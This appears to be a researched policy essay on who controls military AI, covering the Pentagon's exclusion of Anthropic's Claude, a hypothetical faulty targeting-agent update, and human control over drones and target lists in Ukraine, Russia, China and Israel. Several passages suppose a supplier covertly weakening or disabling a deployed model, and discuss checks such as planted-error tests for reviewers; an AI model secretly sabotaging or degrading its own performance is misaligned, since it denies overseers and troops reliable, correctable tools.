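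Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the events from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the new wording. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also barred contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work.

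The government had based these measures on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

In the second case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing tasks that the contract allowed (quoted by Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

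On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). No decision had appeared by early December, so the exclusion remained in force.

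### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Commanders also need to know in advance what their software will do. If every supplier banned different uses, a headquarters running several models might have to work out during an attack which one it could use. A loosely worded ban could also rule out uses that many critics of autonomous weapons accept, such as a ship's automatic defence against missiles.

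A supplier can reply that refusing a job is different from making military policy. Its engineers may know better than the customer where a model fails, as the Air Force's complaint about proprietary models suggests. If they think the model can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, they have a good reason not to let it choose whom to attack, whatever they think of the war. The government can still buy another model or build its own.

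These positions are easier to reconcile than the lawsuits suggest, because a company can state its limits before it signs a contract, and the Pentagon can then decline to sign. It would be more dangerous for a company to secretly weaken or disable a model that troops already depend on, which the Washington court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear. It would also be more dangerous for the government to punish a company for refusing by shutting it out of other firms' work, which could frighten suppliers out of reporting a real fault. The California judge's finding of retaliation is closer to this second danger.

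"Any lawful use" terms also make Congress more important, because contracts that contain them allow whatever the law allows. A new statute would narrow all of those contracts at once. Gillibrand's bill would put versions of both of Anthropic's limits into law by restricting autonomous weapons and the use of AI to track people inside the United States. Elected legislators would then have set the limits, which would largely answer the objection about accountability.

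Anthropic's terms restrained the Pentagon less than the size of the dispute suggests. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude to propose targets in Iran, and the terms did not prevent this because a person still approved the attacks. As of April there was no public evidence of a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so one of Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons, mainly concerned a possible future use. On 1 May, nine weeks after Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026).

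A single company's refusal therefore can't block a use for long if its competitors will allow it. But replacing a model takes longer than signing a new contract. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, and more than three weeks later Huamani said the removal of Claude was still under way. The lawsuits may have contributed to the delay. Either way, a supplier seems to have more influence over how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI than over what it eventually does with it.

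### One faulty update

Suppose an update in January 2027 makes the brigade's agent much worse at telling rocket launchers from flatbed lorries. The table gives estimates of when each outside check could respond if nobody in the brigade noticed.

| | How they might find out | What they could do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its own tests, or a complaint from the Army | Offer a corrected version | Days after finding the fault |
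| Central AI office | A report from the Army | Warn other users and change its guidance | Weeks after a report |
| Congress | A whistleblower, a journalist or a required notice | Withhold money for fiscal 2028 | From October 2027 |
| GAO | A request from Congress to investigate | Publish findings and recommendations | February 2029, if it took as long as the last audit |

The supplier could act fastest but might have no access to the brigade's classified video. Under the White House's June memorandum, it would also need government approval to make a material change to the model. That rule protects troops from a sudden withdrawal of the model, but the Pentagon would need a quick way to approve urgent repairs. Congress could hold a hearing before October, but that would not switch the agent off.

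Courts would probably not help. In 2010 the full appeals court in Washington refused to review the 1998 American missile strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, because it considered the decision to strike a matter for the elected branches. Judges have been much more willing to hear contractors' complaints about lost business, so the company that supplied the model would have a better chance of a hearing than the people whose lorries the drones attacked.

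Congress, auditors and suppliers all depend on someone near the weapon to count its errors. Gillibrand's bill would give suppliers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report a theft or tampering and seven days to report a serious weakness or dangerous behaviour. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. A similar deadline for units to report when their reviewers start missing more of the errors planted to test them could expose the problem within weeks. The testing office would need to receive the figures at the same time as the unit's superiors, or an official in a hurry could withhold them.

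## How the answer differs in Ukraine, Russia, China and Israel

Many of the checks described so far depend on American institutions, such as an independent audit office and a legislature that controls the military budget. American forces have also adopted AI without having to defend their own cities. Ukraine, Russia, China and Israel each differ from the United States in at least one of these ways, so they offer a rough test of whether the American experience is typical. The evidence is very uneven. Ukraine publishes monthly counts of its drone strikes, while China reveals almost nothing about how its officers would approve such a strike.

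### Ukraine's drone crews and their points

Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch in 2024, but crews in other units carry out most of the country's drone strikes. In June 2026, Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* ("Unmanned Systems Forces") reported that the branch accounted for 35 per cent of the targets hit, with only 2.5 per cent of military personnel. Ukraine said its drones had killed or wounded 35,000 Russian soldiers in December 2025, and the branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, claimed about 13,000 of them for the branch, according to Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025*.

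Part of the pressure came from a shortage of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that machines increasingly hold the front line. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted over a million verified drone strikes between January and mid-July in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). The monthly figure rose from about 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. The Office of the President of Ukraine had reported nearly 820,000 targets for the whole of 2025. By late September 2026, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov attributed 95 per cent of battlefield strikes to drones, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). Ukraine has an interest in reporting high numbers, though it counts only strikes it can verify.

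Units earn points for these strikes and spend them on equipment in an online market called Brave1. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* lists 40 points for destroying a tank and 120 for using a drone to capture a soldier alive. By spring 2026, about 95 per cent of drone units had joined the scheme, and they had ordered equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias, a little over $300 million, that year (Interfax-Ukraine, *Over 181,000 drones, EW systems and other equipment delivered to front*, 2026).

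Central purchasing is much larger. By July the state had signed contracts for $8 billion of drones for the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). But the front line influences this spending too, because the General Staff decides what to buy using units' requests and a ranking of drones based on combat data. A Ukrainian crew therefore has far more say over its equipment than the hypothetical American brigade.

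The points could also affect whether a crew holds its fire. Andriy Dovbenko, a Ukrainian defence industry expert quoted by Army Technology, objects that the scheme gives no credit for saving lives. It evidently gives none for a justified decision not to fire either. Suppose a drone always hits its target, replacing it costs the crew 2 points, and a verified hit on a tank earns 40. The crew would gain points on average by attacking whenever the chance that the object is a tank exceeds 5 per cent. If the crew also lost 100 points for hitting the wrong object, the chance would have to exceed about 73 per cent. Orders and the law of war restrain crews as well, and civilians have left much of the front, but a penalty for wrong strikes would still make the incentive safer.

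The scheme has a large advantage for oversight because Ukraine records the strikes it counts. Auditors could check a random sample of the footage for mistakes, if units also had to hand over footage of strikes for which they claimed no points.

### Decisions that Ukrainian drones take over

Most drones in Ukraine still depend on a pilot. Steckler describes the vast majority as far from autonomous, and notes that a growing number trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. According to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, cable-guided drones now make up 70 per cent of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This weakens the argument that jamming pushes forces towards weapons without operators, at least at short range, since a drone can carry only a limited length of cable.

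Other drones rely on terminal guidance, in which a person selects the target and software steers the last part of the attack. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes this arrangement in a report on drones that hunt other drones. If the link fails a kilometre from the target and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, the pilot cannot call off the attack during the last 36 seconds.

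Software may also influence the choice of target. Someone quoted in Martyshchenko's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda praised AI that spots a target from a kilometre away when the operator may not see it. An operator who can't see the target can refuse to attack, but has little independent evidence for refusing.

Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in about three months, and most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting, a defence source told Rozouvan (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026). The Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, can fly more than 200 kilometres and detect, track and attack targets autonomously.

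That description fits two different missions. In one, planners choose a particular target, such as a fuel depot, and the Hornet's software finds it by matching the building to a picture. In the other, they send the Hornet to search a road for military lorries, and the software chooses which one to hit. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones fly pre-programmed routes, though people still control some of those sent against valuable targets. This suggests that the first kind of mission is common, but we can't tell from a route what the software may attack at the end of it.

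Hornets are also a small part of the war, since Ukraine counted twenty times as many verified drone strikes in June alone. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy expects the balance to change and has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

### Russia's central command

Russia's drone effort also began outside its regular military. Civilian engineers and volunteers develop designs in garages, and the state then pays to mass-produce those that work in battle. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* gives the Molniya attack drone as an example. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* estimates that unmanned systems now conduct up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions.

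Russia's leadership has gradually brought this activity under central control. In August 2024 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov created Rubicon, an elite drone centre that develops, buys and uses drones and trains their crews. FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) explains that its detachments get equipment directly from manufacturers and give them feedback, which partly makes up for slow adaptation elsewhere. By November 2025 Russia also had a separate drone branch, whose units fight under a "unified plan" (Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025)). The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, in *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, expects about 190 battalions, mostly within the existing services. It thinks the aim is almost certainly to centralise command and oversight and to absorb the many improvised units.

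RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* argues that Russian forces change their tactics and technology quickly but their organization very slowly. It attributes the slowness mainly to politics, because the regime sees initiative by junior commanders as a threat. Senior officers benefit from obeying, and reports become more positive as they move up the chain of command. Russia also lacks professional sergeants with real authority, so more decisions go to officers who may not know what is happening at the front.

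Russia has probably gone further than Ukraine with machines that act alone, even though its leadership is so wary of initiative. Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted V2U drones had computers powerful enough for AI targeting but lacked the communications parts an operator would need to control them. CSIS concludes from this and the drones' behaviour in battle that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and that it kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. The missing parts are better evidence of autonomy than a manufacturer's claims, because an operator can't approve a target without a communications link.

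On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with 35 jet-powered drones and killed ten people, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelenskyy, said Ukrainian jamming had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones had to find targets with their onboard systems. The attack damaged buildings including four apartment blocks, the National Opera House and the German Embassy (New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026)). The analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia is using such raids to calibrate its AI guidance, as Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

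If Beskrestnov is right, nobody in Russia chose the opera house, but someone did choose to send the drones to a crowded city where jamming was likely, and so gave up control over which building they hit. The account comes from one side on the day of the attack. Russian planners may have wanted to hit civilian areas anyway, in which case the drones' poor aim would not have troubled them.

### Party control in China

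The People's Liberation Army serves the Chinese Communist Party rather than the state. In larger units, a commander shares leadership with a political commissar of equal rank, who is responsible for loyalty, discipline and personnel. A party committee makes major decisions collectively, but in an emergency the commander may act first and report to it afterwards.

The party also openly doubts its officers' judgment. Since about 2015 the military press has complained of "five incapables", meaning that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. The party doesn't fully trust the people who watch the officers either. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior figures, including Miao Hua, who had run the department responsible for the commissars.

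Chinese leaders may prefer machines to human soldiers because a machine has no political ambitions and can't join a faction. Planning software could also make up for weak commanders and let headquarters direct small units more closely. Leaders who think their colonels can't make operational decisions have less reason than American leaders to insist on a colonel's approval.

One could also infer the opposite, that party leaders will fear machines they can't supervise. A commissar can question an officer, read his file and have him removed, but none of this works on a neural network. Autonomous weapons would also act before a party committee could meet. The engineers who update the software could gain power that the party used to keep from generals, and an enemy who corrupted the software might turn many weapons against their own side at once.

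Both inferences can be right, but about different systems. The party could welcome software that advises officers and records what they do, while restricting weapons that attack on their own. It could also accept autonomy in a missile with a narrow task but not in a drone that patrols for hours. Russia's leaders distrust initiative in officers but have apparently tolerated autonomy in the V2U drone, which gives some support to the first inference. But Russia adopted that drone under heavy jamming, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

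Public documents don't settle how much human control China will keep over military AI. In 2020 China made "intelligentization", its word for adopting AI and related technology, an official aim of military modernization. It has endorsed safety and control in a position paper for the United Nations, but unlike the United States it has no formal principles for military AI, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That suggests Xi wants to keep the gravest decision in human hands, but we can infer little from it about small drones. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese journal articles, found that Chinese defence experts worry about poor data and unreliable systems, much as American experts do.

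Chinese companies probably have less power to impose conditions than Anthropic had. The Belfer Center notes that Chinese law requires them to cooperate with state security bodies on request. If control moves away from Chinese officers, it is therefore more likely to go to the Communist Party than to a supplier.

### Israel's target lists

Israel built its targeting software within existing intelligence units instead of creating a new branch for it. The army used the software heavily after Hamas killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages on 7 October 2023, because it wanted to strike quickly at an enemy hidden in a dense city. Two programs became well known: Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender, which the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call described in April 2024.

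Six intelligence officers told the two outlets that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was a man. They knew from a sample that the software was wrong about one time in ten. They also said the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant, and often attacked these militants at home with unguided bombs.

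Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. It would take 8,880 hours at 14.4 minutes each, the time available in the earlier example of twenty reviewers. An error rate of 10 per cent across the list would mean 3,700 wrong names, although the army did not attack everyone on it.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. But in a February 2023 lecture, which the Guardian later reported, the head of an Israeli military intelligence AI centre described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones. This casts doubt on the army's denial that it used AI to identify militants. He also insisted that people made the final decisions, which is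 consistent with what the army said about analysts.

Later reporting revealed more about the orders than about the software. In December 2024 the New York Times described an order issued about six and a half hours after the Hamas attack began. It let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Many earlier strikes had been allowed only if no civilians were expected to be hurt. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules and said its strikes remained lawful. The speed of the order recalls Stark's submarine order of 1941. Whatever Lavender recommended, senior commanders made one of the most important choices when they set the permitted number of civilian deaths.

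The Belfer Center describes Gospel and Lavender as systems for high-precision targeting. They may well have located some people precisely, but those people could still have been listed by mistake, and a large bomb could still harm their neighbours. Without the strike records, the officers' accounts are good evidence that quick approval occurred, but weaker evidence of how common it was.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli defence ministry unit, after the Guardian reported that military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers. The dispute was about surveillance, and Microsoft did not gain a say over individual strikes.

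### What tracks the human role

The table sets the cases side by side.

| | War pressure | Regime | Organization | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Invasion, jamming and too few infantry | Elected government | Separate branch, with most strikes by other units | Pilots choose most targets; some long-range drones may choose their own |
| Russia | Jamming and heavy losses in a war it started | Personal rule | Separate branch since 2025, with most units in older services | Pilots still fly most drones; the V2U probably chooses targets alone |
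| China | No major war | Party rule | Shared command by officers and commissars | Unknown in combat |
| Israel | Surprise attack and demand for targets | Elected government | Existing intelligence units | A person approves each strike, in some cases reportedly within seconds |

Whether a country has a separate drone branch explains little about how much human control it keeps. Russia reportedly deployed the V2U, an autonomous attack drone, months before its drone branch existed, and Israel shortened human review without creating a branch. The type of government explains somewhat more, because Russia's leaders can ignore civilian casualties more easily than an elected government that depends on foreign aid. But Israel, a democracy, loosened its limits on civilian deaths within hours of the October 7 attack.

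The human role varies most closely with war pressure. The strongest evidence is change within countries. Israel rewrote its rules on the day of the attack, and jamming gave Ukraine and Russia a reason to build drones that could finish an attack on their own. Comparing the countries adds much less, because China is the only one at peace and nobody outside it knows what its officers would do in a war. That leaves no peaceful case to compare with the other three.

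With only four countries, a feature could easily match the strength of the human role perfectly by luck. If coin tosses decided whether each country had the feature and whether its human role was strong or weak, the two would line up perfectly, either directly or in reverse, one time in eight. With three independent features, at least one would do so about a third of the time. Any ranking of war pressure, regime and organization as explanations is therefore tentative.

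In Ukraine, the National Guard kept its pilots connected to their drones by cable, while the long-range Hornet drones mostly relied on AI targeting. None of the three factors explains this difference, since both served the same government in the same war and faced jamming. But the Hornets had to fly more than 200 kilometres, much too far for a cable.
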